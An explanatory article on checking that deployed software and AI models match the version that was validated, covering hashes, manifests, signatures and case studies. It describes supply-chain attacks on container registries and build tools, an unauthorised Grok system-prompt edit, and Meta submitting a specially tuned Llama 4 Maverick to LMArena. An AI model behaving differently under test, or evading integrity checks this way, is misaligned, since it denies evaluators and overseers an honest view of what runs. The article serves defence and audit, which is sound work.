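# Verifying that deployed software is the software that was validated: hashes, signatures and substitution in regulated AI

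## What does it mean for deployed software to match the validated version?

Many kinds of software need approval before use, including the software in medical devices, voting machines and slot machines, the systems that run pharmaceutical production lines, and more recently AI models that read medical images. A regulator, a test laboratory or a company's own quality department examines one particular version and approves it. The clinic or factory then runs a copy that other people installed on other machines, perhaps months later and after several updates. Verifying deployed software means checking whether that copy is still the approved version.

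The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines *validation* in *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) as confirmation by objective evidence that a program's specifications fit its users' needs and its intended use, and that the program can consistently meet its requirements. The evidence applies to only one version. After any change, even a small one, FDA expects the developer to re-establish the validation status, because a local edit can have effects throughout a complex program. Of 242 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 that FDA attributed to software, 192 came from defects introduced by changes made after the product first shipped. FDA's newer guidance, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), which covers AI tools and cloud services, describes a "validated state" that should last throughout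 the software's life cycle.

Two copies of an AI system can have identical files and still give different results. In 2002, FDA described copying software as "reproduction that can be easily verified". That is about right for a program on a chip inside an infusion pump, but an AI system has more parts, often on several machines.

The *validated release* is the exact set of files and settings on which the testers ran the approved tests. An *artefact* is any file or bundle of files that people build, store and deploy. SLSA's *Build*, part of an industry specification for software supply chains, also defines an artefact as immutable, so an edited file counts as a new artefact. *Substitution* means running anything other than the validated release, whether by accident or on purpose. The term does not imply wrongdoing. For example, restoring last year's model from a backup is a substitution.

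*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) calls the underlying difficulty the "edit problem". Whoever stores information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. One of the paper's examples is a model modified between the audit and the delivery. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still listed verifiable audits as an unsolved problem.

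### A hospital and its X-ray model

Suppose a hospital buys a triage model for chest X-rays. The model estimates the probability of a collapsed lung in each X-ray, and the software moves suspicious cases to the top of the radiologists' queue. The supplier delivers a container image with the program, two weight files, which hold the numbers the model learned in training, and a settings file with the decision threshold. A test laboratory ran several thousand X-rays through these components on one type of graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does the model's arithmetic, and the regulator approved the product based on those results. A year later, the head of radiology wants to know whether the hospital's server is still running what the laboratory tested.

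A *container image* is a program packaged with the libraries and files it needs to run. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) describes it as a read-only snapshot of a file system, made of stacked layers. People usually fetch an image by its *tag*, a readable label such as "latest", which the label's owner can later point at different contents.

A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called the *digest*. Changing even one bit of the file produces a very different digest, and for a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same digest. A trusted digest from the time of validation can therefore serve as a *reference value*, and anyone can hash the file on the server and compare the result with it.

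A *signature* is a value that someone computes from a digest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the digest, but this check does not show whether the file is fit for use.

### From source code to running process

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, the specification behind the definition above) lists threats for every link between the producer of software and its user. The hospital's model passes through the same links and some that ordinary software does not have.

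Matching the validated version starts with the source code and training data. A programmer with access to the code, or an outsider who breaks into the system that stores it, can slip in an unreviewed change. The data can change even if nobody touches the code. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that an outside provider may alter how it cleans its data without issuing a new version number.

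Training then turns the data into weights. If the supplier trains the model twice with the same procedure on the same machines, the two sets of weights will differ, because small variations in scheduling and rounding compound over millions of steps. A retrained model is therefore a new model. After training, engineers often convert the weights into another form. The most common conversion, *quantisation*, stores the numbers at lower precision so that the model needs less memory and computation. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that the converted file tends to keep the old name even though its numerical behaviour has changed.

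During the build, a server compiles the code, downloads the libraries and assembles the container image. The wrong build settings, a newer library or a compromised build server can each change the result. Many packages go into a build. Cesarano and Monperrus put together a typical AI stack of 48 open-source projects and found that it pulled in 11,508 packages, totaling about 392 million lines of code.

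The finished files go to a registry, a storage service from which customers download them. Someone with stolen credentials can upload a different file, a mirror site can serve an altered copy, and the supplier can move a tag to a new image. At deployment, the hospital's own staff may pick the wrong package, pair the right container with old weights, or carry over a settings file from the trial installation. Large installations also have routing rules that decide which version of a model answers which request, so an administrator can send all traffic to another model without altering any artefact.

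Even when the correct files are installed, the running software may be a different version, because the process that reads the X-rays runs code already loaded into memory. If it started in March and someone replaced the files on disk in June, it may keep running the March version until the next restart. A check of the disk would then wrongly indicate that the June version was running.

### What determines the behaviour

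Code and weights are the obvious parts of an AI system, but other parts, such as preprocessing, are easier to overlook. In the chest X-ray pipeline of *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), the software decodes files with 10 to 16 bits per pixel, applies two lookup tables, inverts images whose brightness scale is reversed, rescales everything to 8 bits and shrinks each image to 320 × 320 pixels before passing it to the model. It also runs the mirror image through the model and averages the two probabilities. None of these steps is stored in the weight files. If an update dropped the inversion step, the model would receive some images as negatives even though its weights had not changed.

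Smaller differences in how the software prepares images can also affect performance. *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* (2025) reports that changing how the software normalised brightness made a breast-density classifier perform somewhat better on images from one make of scanner. In *DALE-CT* (2026), a model for chest CT scans performed better when the software cropped the images to the body, but slightly worse at 512 pixels than at 256, having trained only on smaller crops. An engineer who raises the resolution to improve the system has therefore changed it, and may have made it worse.

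The decision threshold turns a probability into an action. If the model gives an X-ray a probability of 0.34, a threshold of 0.30 sends it to the top of the queue and one of 0.40 leaves it where it was. So editing one line in a settings file can change the rate of missed cases, even if every other file stays the same.

Language models add further parts. The *tokenizer* splits text into units and gives each a number. It has to match the weights, or the model will receive the wrong numbers. The *prompt template* is the fixed text that the software places around each user's input, and the *system prompt* holds standing instructions. Many systems also have filters that block or rewrite answers, or a document collection, updated every week, that the model draws on. A hospital that used a language model to draft radiology reports would have to include all of these parts in the validated release.

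Then there is the arithmetic itself. Computers store most fractions approximately and round after each operation, so the order of a sum affects its result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) has a neat illustration:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

In the first line, the 0.1 vanishes when the computer rounds the huge number. A neural network does very many such sums, and their order depends on the libraries, the type and number of GPUs, and how many requests the server is handling at the time. The lab sent one question 1,000 times to a large language model at temperature 0, the setting at which the model always picks the most probable next word, and got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the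 engineers rewrote the calculations so that the server's load no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the test server was noticeably slower.

How large such effects can be depends on how many bits the software uses for each number. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), changes in GPU type, GPU count and batch size (the number of requests the server processes together) can alter a model's answers in 16-bit formats, and 32-bit arithmetic largely removes the problem. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also lists driver versions and library updates as causes.

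Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, gave ordinary medical questions to one language model in a standard set-up, then gave the same questions to the same weights running on two GPUs under DeepSpeed, a common serving framework. About a quarter of the outputs differed on two question sets, and 46% differed on a third. Some of these differences may be the run-to-run variation that Thinking Machines Lab found, and a different output is not necessarily a worse one.

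The evidence is weaker for an image classifier like the hospital's. Wang and colleagues searched for tiny alterations to an image that would leave the answer correct in the reference set-up but make it wrong in the distributed one. They succeeded for 21% to 27% of images with ResNet-18, a small standard image model. Because they searched for these failures deliberately, the figures don't give an error rate for everyday X-rays. The results do fit the explanation that rounding changes the answer only when the model is nearly undecided. At the hospital, that would mean the X-rays with scores closest to the threshold.

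### Same bytes, same source, same behaviour

People who report that the deployed software "matches" the validated version may mean that the files are bit-for-bit identical, that the files are a faithful build of the reviewed source code, or that the system gives the same outputs as in the tests. Each of these can be true while the other two are false.

Suppose an intruder tampered with the supplier's build server before the laboratory received the container image. The hospital would run exactly the bytes the laboratory tested, and every digest would match, but those bytes would not correspond to the reviewed source. If the hospital also used a different GPU from the laboratory's, the software might give different results for a few borderline X-rays.

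Suppose the hospital's staff rebuild the container image themselves a year later from the reviewed source and the original recipe. Even if nobody tampers with anything, the build picks up a new timestamp and a newer image-processing library that shrinks pictures slightly differently, so both the bytes and some of the outputs change. Such differences are normal. Malka and colleagues repeated 5,298 container image builds from 2023 less than two years later, and 72% still completed. They could compare 1,116 of the new images with the originals. None had the same digest as its original, only four contained identical files, and only 70 had the same packages at the same versions.

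In a third case, an attacker replaces the program with a modified one that scores every X-ray exactly as before but also copies the patients' images to an outside server. The source code and the bytes both differ from the validated version, but a test of the model's outputs would not detect the change.

One comparison can sometimes test both of the first two kinds of sameness. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build *reproducible* only if any party, given the same source, build environment and instructions, can recreate the artefact bit by bit. If a supplier's build meets this definition, comparing digests also tests whether the build was faithful. This does not work for trained weights, because training does not repeat exactly. A digest can show that the hospital has the right weight file, but not how the supplier produced it.

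### Who might cause the mismatch

The mildest case is a careless operator, such as a technician who loads last year's weights. The technician isn't trying to hide the mistake, so anyone who compares the file's digest with the reference value will find it. An outside attacker will try to defeat that comparison, for example by replacing both the file and its published digest if they are on the same server. An insider at the supplier or the hospital already has valid passwords and perhaps access to the signing key, so protection depends on rules such as requiring a second person to review every change.

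The supplier is the hardest party to check because it writes the code, trains the weights, runs the build, holds the signing key and usually publishes the digests, so most of the evidence available to the hospital comes from the supplier itself. A supplier may deploy a different version without meaning harm, for example to fix a bug while avoiding the cost of a new approval, or to save money by using a quantised model. SLSA can reduce the risk from insiders at an organisation that the customer trusts, but it states that it has no solution for a malicious producer of closed-source software.

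Whether the hospital can detect a problem by comparing digests depends on what the supplier did. If the supplier won approval for one version and shipped another, the digests will differ, as long as the laboratory computed the reference value from the files it tested and did not copy it from the supplier's paperwork. If the unwanted behaviour was already in the version that went to the laboratory, the digests will match and the comparison won't reveal it. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers and returns only the results, the hospital has no file to hash. Cesarano and Monperrus note that such a provider can replace the model without notice, and that the customer may have no way to go back to the old one.

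Handing the reference values to an independent laboratory or regulator helps, but it adds another body that has to be trusted. Bluemke and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. The overseer knows more than anyone else in the chain, and somebody then has to check the overseer.

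## How does running software come to differ from what was validated?

Differences have arisen at nearly every stage, from the code a laboratory reviewed to the routing rules of a live service. The most detailed public accounts come from stock trading, chatbots, developer tools and gambling, where a regulator, a court or the company itself later explained what had gone wrong. Most of these products never had a validated release in the regulatory sense, so the comparison here is with the version the company meant to run.

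### One server out of eight

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because one of its servers was running an old program. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

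Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new trading programme, and Knight wrote new router code for it. This code was supposed to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The programmers also reused a flag, a yes-or-no field in each order that had once switched Power Peg on. A "yes" now meant the new trading programme on a server with the new code, but still meant Power Peg on a server with the old code.

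Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, and a technician missed one of them. Knight had no written procedure for this step and did not require a second technician to check it, so nobody noticed.

Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it once the customer had all the shares ordered. In 2005, after retiring Power Peg, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending small orders with nothing to stop it. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

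Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system had sent Knight staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff did see large positions building up in one account, but the monitoring tool did not display the account's limit and could not block orders. The engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

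A script that hashed the router program on all eight servers and compared the digests with that of the new release would have identified the server that still had the old program days before the market opened. The script would have had to accept only the current release. Knight had once put the old program into service on purpose, so the eighth server would have passed a check against every version Knight had ever approved. The SEC also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control could have stopped the losses early even if nobody knew the cause.

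### Faults in the serving software

Knight's eighth server had the wrong file on it, but a model's output can also get worse for reasons unrelated to its weight files. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the worse answers that some Claude users got in August and September 2025 to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4, went to servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming option with much longer inputs. The error initially affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic sent more requests to those servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The errors were concentrated among some users because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. About 30% of people using Claude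 Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The share of misrouted requests to the same model peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

On 25 August Anthropic installed an incorrect configuration on its TPU servers, which use Google's AI chips. The model then occasionally picked tokens that should have been very improbable, so a question in English might get an answer with Thai characters in the middle. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

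The remaining fault came from an attempted repair. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the serving software then picks one. On the TPUs, some steps of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could give different results for which token was most probable, and sometimes that token was dropped altogether. Engineers had worked around this since December 2024. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code, believed they had removed the root cause, and took out the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a second bug, in a fast approximate search for the most probable tokens, which could return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before and after the search, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it on Claude Haiku 3.5, thought it likely on Opus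 3 and could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. The company does not report what share of traffic this fault or the stray characters affected.

Comparing digests would have helped little here. During the routing error, a server could have had the right files for its own purpose and still have received requests meant for another server. A log of which configuration answered each request would have shown the mistake. A digest of the settings would have revealed the configuration error only if someone had already tested and approved the correct settings. In the last case, the digest would have matched because the engineers deployed the code they meant to deploy.

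Comparing outputs with a trusted implementation could have exposed the token-selection bug, since the same search gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic tested its changes and released them to a small group of users first. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on its live systems. A hospital that uses a hosted model would depend on the supplier to do the same.

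### An edited system prompt

A language model's behaviour depends partly on settings written in plain text, such as its system prompt. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began replying to unrelated posts on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a statement on X that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The edited prompt included an instruction to give a particular response on a political topic. According to xAI, the person, whom it did not name, had got around the company's review process for prompt changes.

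xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for hosting source code, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a team to monitor the bot's answers around the clock. Publication lets outsiders read the prompt that xAI says it uses, but they cannot tell from the published file whether the live bot has received the same text. To check that, the serving software would have to hash the prompt it actually loads and refuse to start if the digest were not on an approved list. Someone other than the prompt's editor would also have to control the list.

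The weights and the program could have stayed the same throughout. If a supplier's validated release had covered only those, an auditor checking on the morning of 14 May would have found that every digest matched.

### Malicious images in a registry

Outside attackers often target the registry because one upload there can reach many customers. The security company Checkmarx publishes KICS, a free scanner that looks for mistakes in configuration files. On 22 April 2026, someone used valid Checkmarx credentials to log in to Docker Hub, a large public registry for container images, and uploaded altered versions of the scanner. According to Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026), the attacker pointed five existing tags, including "latest" and "v2.1.20", at the malicious images and created two new tags.

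The altered scanner scanned files as usual, but it also sent an encrypted copy of its results to the attackers. Those results often included passwords and access keys from configuration files. Customers who tested the scanner by comparing its reports with earlier ones would have found nothing wrong.

The attack had begun a month earlier with a different product. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that malicious versions of Trivy, another security scanner, were available on Docker Hub from 19 to 23 March and could steal the credentials of people who ran them. Checkmarx (2026) traces its own breach to the Trivy attack. It discovered the intrusion on 23 March and began replacing its credentials, but the attackers had cached some that still worked in April. On 9 May they used access from the March breach again to publish an altered Checkmarx plugin for Jenkins, a program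 that automates software builds. The plugin was available for about 31 hours.

Accounts differ on how long the malicious KICS images were available. Checkmarx gives 28 minutes, from 12:31 to 12:59 UTC. WeAreDevelopers' summary of a conference talk, *How Docker caught a supply chain attack in 83 minutes*, gives 83 minutes, and the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security incidents, puts the window at 14:17 to 15:41. Checkmarx lists those later times for a different artefact that the attackers altered the same day, so the shorter figure is probably right for the images. Sophos' *Supply chain attacks hit Checkmarx and Bitwarden developer tools* reports that KICS has been downloaded from Docker Hub more than five million times in total, but Docker's records showed only a small number of users fetching the malicious versions.

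A customer who fetched "v2.1.20" by its tag during those 28 minutes would have received the attackers' image. Checkmarx told customers that the attackers had not overwritten any known safe versions, which is true of the images themselves, since anyone could still fetch them by digest. Docker and Checkmarx both now advise customers to fetch images by digest.

Docker found the attack because a new image had appeared in a repository it monitors, and Checkmarx's source code showed no matching release. Docker then checked the image's *provenance*, a signed record of how, where and from what an artefact was built. The record listed an unfamiliar source repository that was a day old. An automatic rule that accepted only KICS images built from Checkmarx's own source repository could have rejected this one on a customer's machine, even though the attacker had a valid password. Docker credits the combination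 of signals for the discovery and warns that monitoring shortens such attacks but doesn't prevent them. Removing the images from the registry did not delete the copies customers had already stored.

### Altered tools in the build pipeline

An attacker can also compromise software before the finished artefact exists. Many developers build and test their software with GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs. These jobs often include ready-made steps, called "actions", published by other people, and developers usually refer to an action by its tag.

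On 18 May 2026 an attacker moved every tag of two such actions, which help projects manage bug reports and comments. Sharma (2026), in *actions-cool/issues-helper GitHub Action Compromised*, counted 53 moved tags for one and 15 for the other. The attacker created the 53 replacements in just over three minutes and gave each a description in the maintainers' usual style. The new code read passwords and keys from the memory of the job running it and sent them out. Jobs were safe only if they referred to the action by the full hash of a known good version.

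GitHub disabled both actions the next day, citing a violation of its terms of service (The Hacker News, 2026). Jobs that depended on them failed because they could no longer download the code. But nobody moved the tags back, so when both actions became available again on 16 September, jobs that referred to them by tag resumed downloading the malicious code, called Mini Shai-Hulud, without any further action by the attackers. Zanki (2026) made the return public on 24 September for the security company Socket, in *Re-Enabled GitHub Actions Expose Thousands of Repositories to Mini Shai-Hulud*.

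About 15,000 repositories depended on the larger of the two actions, according to *Отключённые GitHub Actions ожили с вредоносными тегами и снова начали красть секреты* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on Socket's findings. Socket could not determine how many of them used tags, so the number of projects that ran the malicious code may be much smaller. GitHub had disabled the actions again by 25 September, but Socket could not find out why they had come back.

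This malware stole credentials and did not alter the software that the jobs were building. But code that runs inside a build job may well be able to alter it, as attackers showed in 2020 when they inserted a backdoor into SolarWinds' network software. If attackers altered a medical supplier's program this way before the laboratory received it, comparing digests would not reveal the change. Fixing each build tool by its hash would have protected the supplier from the moved tags, provided that the version it originally chose was clean.

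### A test version that differed from the release

Sometimes the testers never receive the product that customers will get. On 5 April 2025 Meta released the weights of a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score put Meta in second place, but it belonged to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick that was different from the weights people could download.

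Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so the substitution was not secret. But LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to optimise for human preference. The site added the released version a few days later, and it ranked 32nd.

LMArena doesn't approve products, but a supplier could mislead a regulator in the same way by giving the test laboratory a specially tuned model and selling a different one. Buyers could detect the switch with a reference value that the laboratory had computed itself, but only if the laboratory had the model's files. If it tests the model over the internet, as LMArena's voters did, it has to trust the supplier about which model is answering.

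### Insiders with approved software

Part of Ron Harris's job at the Nevada Gaming Control Board, the state's gambling regulator, was to look for weaknesses in gambling machine programs. In the early 1990s he altered some slot machines so that they paid out when a player inserted coins in a particular sequence. The machines would have seemed ordinary to anyone who played normally. Hashing the program on the chip could have exposed the change, but only if the inspector used equipment and reference values that Harris could not alter.

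The police caught Harris through another scheme, after an accomplice tried in 1995 to collect a $100,000 prize from keno, a lottery-style game, at an Atlantic City casino. Harris had not altered the keno software, but had used access to its code to work out how the machine generated random numbers and so predict the draw. Even daily digest comparisons would not have revealed the problem, because the weakness was in the approved program.

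Eddie Tipton was the head of information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association, which runs draws for American state lotteries, and had written its random number generator. He added code that made the numbers predictable on three dates a year, if the draw fell on certain days of the week and after a certain time in the evening. He and several associates won, or tried to claim, prizes in five states between 2005 and 2011, including a Hot Lotto jackpot of about $16.5 million. Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017.

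Testing the generator's output on any other day would have shown properly random numbers. Press reports about the forensic examination said the code was added after an outside firm had audited the machine. If so, comparing the installed software with the auditors' digest would have revealed the change. If the code was there before the audit, only a careful reading of the source could have found it.

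### Error and malice compared

Mistakes and attacks often reach the running system because one person or one password is enough to change it. Knight did not require a second technician to check the change, the person who edited Grok's prompt bypassed the reviewers, and the attacker needed only one set of credentials to replace the KICS images. Requiring a second approval therefore helps against both mistakes and attacks, although it helps less against an insider whom colleagues trust to do the checking.

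Accidental and deliberate changes differ mainly in how the altered software behaves. Knight's router went wrong within minutes, and the whole market could see it. The KICS attackers kept the scanner working, and Harris and Tipton each chose a trigger that ordinary use or testing would hardly ever set off. Behavioural tests are therefore much better at finding accidents than deliberate changes. Accidents can still take a long time to find. Anthropic's routing error went on for weeks before the company understood it, while Docker noticed the malicious images within about half an hour. Accidents can also cost more, as Knight's loss was many times the jackpot that Tipton tried to take.

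An attack and a mistake can also combine. An attacker moved the tags in May 2026, but the return of the malicious actions in September may have been an administrative mistake.

| Case | Where the difference entered | Check that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Installation on one of eight servers | Comparing every server's digest with the current release |
| Claude, 2025 | Routing, configuration and token selection | Logging the configuration behind each answer; continuous output tests on live servers |
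| Grok, 2025 | System prompt | Second approval; hashing the prompt when it loads |
| Checkmarx KICS, 2026 | Registry | Fetching by digest; checking provenance |
| GitHub Actions, 2026 | Tools used in build jobs | Fixing each tool by the hash of a known good version |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 2025 | Version given to the testers | Reference value computed by the tester |
| Ron Harris, early 1990s | Programs in slot machines | Hashing by an independent inspector |
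| Eddie Tipton, 2005–2011 | Random number generator | Auditors' own digest, or source review if the code was there before the audit |

Published cases do not show how common each cause is. Knight's mistake became public because it disturbed the stock market, and security companies have a commercial reason to publicise attacks. A hospital that finds last year's weights on its server and replaces them has little reason to tell anyone, and undetected substitutions are never reported. FDA's recall figures from the 1990s do not show how common each cause is either, because they count defects that developers introduced when they changed a product, and a hospital can have such a defect while running the version that the manufacturer intended.

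## What does comparing hashes prove?

If the digest of a file on the hospital's server equals the reference value, the file has exactly the same bytes as the file used to compute that value. The match does not show who wrote the file, whether the server is using it, or whether anyone tested it. The result is also reliable only if the program that compares the values works correctly. In 2020 an examiner in Texas found that the checking program for a widely used voting system reported a match even when it had no reference value to compare with.

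### How hard it is to forge a match

Container registries and voting systems both use SHA-256, a hash function adopted as a US government standard. It cuts a file into 512-bit blocks and mixes each block into a running 256-bit value in 64 steps. The value after the last block is the digest. People usually write it as 64 hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f), each of which stands for four bits. The digest of the text "hello world" starts with b94d27b9 and that of "Hello World" with a591a6d4, although the two texts differ by only two bits.

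There are 2²⁵⁶ possible digests and many more possible files, so different files with the same digest must exist. How hard they are to find depends on which of the files the attacker controls.

An outsider who wants to replace the hospital's weight file undetected has to find a different file with the same digest as the existing one. Cryptographers call such a file a *second preimage*. Finding one by trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

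A dishonest supplier has an easier task, because it can write both a good file for the laboratory and a bad one for the hospitals. It needs only a *collision*, which is any two files with the same digest. Among *k* files there are about *k*²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2²⁵⁶, so the supplier can expect a match after roughly 2¹²⁸ files. Even so, a billion computers that each hashed a billion files a second would need about 11 trillion years to hash that many.

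These figures assume that nobody knows a shortcut. Cryptographers look for shortcuts by attacking weakened versions of SHA-256 with fewer than its full 64 steps. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the first practical collision attack on 35 steps, up from 31. A follow-up, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), cut the work for 36 steps to 2⁵⁸·¹, within practical reach. It also gave the first attack on 38 steps, but at 2¹⁰⁴·³ that attack needs far too much computation to carry out. The method did not work on 39 steps of SHA-256. For the harder problem of finding a file to fit a given digest, *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 47 steps, but only in theory.

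SHA-256 still has a security margin, though it shrank in 2026. A hash function's decline can take years. According to Cimpanu, in *SHA-1 Collision Attacks are Now Actually Practical and a Looming Danger*, the older SHA-1 function was broken in theory in 2005, and the first real collision followed in 2017. A supplier whose devices will be in use for fifteen years could record a SHA-512 digest next to each SHA-256 one, which adds almost no work. The US National Security Agency (NSA) already specifies SHA-384 or SHA-512 in its current set of approved algorithms (Stern, 2026).

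In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Many systems use these curves for signatures and for agreeing on encryption keys. The curves are unrelated to SHA-256, despite the shared number. The advisory's list of algorithms to look for contains no hash function, although the list covers only keys, signatures and certificates.

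Some devices use a *cyclic redundancy check* (CRC) instead of a cryptographic hash. A CRC treats the file as one long number, divides it by a fixed number using a special kind of arithmetic, and keeps the remainder, which is often 32 bits long. Random damage to a file has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of leaving a 32-bit remainder unchanged, so a CRC is good at detecting a faulty download or a failing disk. But the arithmetic is so simple that an attacker can change a file at will and then use an ordinary laptop to find, in a fraction of a second, four extra bytes that restore the original remainder. FDA therefore tells device manufacturers not to rely on CRCs for security.

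### One digest for a whole release

A release usually contains many files. A *manifest* lists each file with its digest, and hashing the manifest gives one digest for the whole release.

The digest of a container image usually means the digest of its manifest, a short text file that lists the size and digest of every layer and of the image's built-in settings. If someone changes one byte in a layer, that layer's digest changes. The manifest then has to list the new digest, so the manifest's own digest changes too.

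A tag only links a name to a manifest, so the attackers could redirect the tags of Checkmarx's scanner. Nobody can redirect a digest, because it is computed from the contents. When a hospital's server requests an image by digest, it hashes whatever arrives and rejects anything that does not match, even if an attacker controls the registry.

The hospital's release needs a larger manifest, because its weights and settings are outside the container image. Suppose the supplier has also added a language model that drafts a report on each X-ray. The model has 70 billion weights at two bytes each, which makes 140 GB. The manifest might look like this, with made-up sizes for the other files:

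| Entry | Size | Example of a change that would alter the digest |
|---|---|---|
| Container image | 8 GB | A newer image-processing library |
| Two X-ray weight files | 30 MB each | Retraining |
| Language model weights, in 30 files | 140 GB | Quantisation |
| Tokenizer | 10 MB | One added token |
| Prompt template | 2 KB | One reworded instruction |
| Decision thresholds | 1 KB | Changing 0.30 to 0.40 |

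The laboratory should keep the manifest file itself, because a new manifest that lists the same files in a different order will have a different digest. The checking program should also report any file on the server that the manifest does not list. Otherwise an attacker could leave every listed file alone and add a plug-in that the software loads automatically. The supplier can also sign the manifest.

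Fisa (2026) describes Caleta, a small program that makes this kind of check before starting a language model on a local computer. Its manifest lists the model's name, licence, source, file path, size and SHA-256 digest, and the settings for running it. Caleta starts the model only if the file is present and its size and digest match the manifest. If the manifest also includes a digest for the serving program, it must give that program's exact location, because the operating system might otherwise run another program with the same name.

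Fisa says that a match does not show whether the manifest is truthful, who published the model, or whether the model file is safe to open. Someone could also replace the file after it is checked but before it is loaded. Caleta keeps a record of each run, but the record is unsigned and comes from the program it describes, so it cannot prove anything to a third party.

Hashing large models is fairly quick. The time is the file size divided by the speed of the disk or the processor, whichever is slower. One core of a recent server processor with built-in SHA-256 instructions can hash roughly 2 GB a second, so 140 GB takes about 70 seconds if the disk can read that fast. With a solid-state drive that reads 0.5 GB a second, it would take nearly five minutes, and with a hard disk that reads 0.2 GB a second, about twelve. Because the weights are in 30 files, the server can hash several at once.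 The hospital could easily repeat the check every night or whenever the software starts, but not before every X-ray.

### Settings outside the manifest

A program can behave differently even though every file on its manifest is unchanged.

When staff start a container, they can attach, or *mount*, a folder from the server. If they mount it at the same path as a folder inside the image, the program reads the server's files instead of the image's. The hospital could mount a folder with last year's thresholds this way without changing the image's digest.

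*Environment variables* are short settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Many programs let them override the settings file. If a technician starts the X-ray software with a variable that sets the threshold to 0.40, the settings file will still contain 0.30 and its digest will match. Caleta deletes several such variables before it starts the model, but Fisa does not promise that this will cover every option added in future versions of the serving program.

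Some programs also download their prompts, or even their weights, each time they start. The supplier can then change the prompt on its own server without changing any file at the hospital. To detect this, as with Grok's system prompt, the software would have to hash the text it actually loads.

A more general remedy is for the program to combine all its settings, whatever their source, write them out in a fixed order and hash that list. The supplier would first have to separate settings that may differ between hospitals, such as network addresses and passwords, from those that affect the results, because otherwise no hospital's digest would match the laboratory's. This check also relies on the program to report its own settings accurately.

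### The Texas voting machines

Election Systems & Software (ES&S) is the largest American maker of voting machines. A test laboratory examines its new software, the federal Election Assistance Commission (EAC) certifies it, and Texas then has its own examiners review it. In *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.1.0* (2020), Brian Mechler, a Texas examiner and an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, reported problems with the program that compared the hashes, with some of the reference values, and with who carried out the check.

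To check a DS200, a scanner that counts paper ballots, an official copied the scanner's software to one USB drive. A second drive held the checking scripts and the file of trusted hashes. The official then started a separate computer from a Linux DVD and ran the scripts, which hashed the copied software and compared the results with the trusted hashes.

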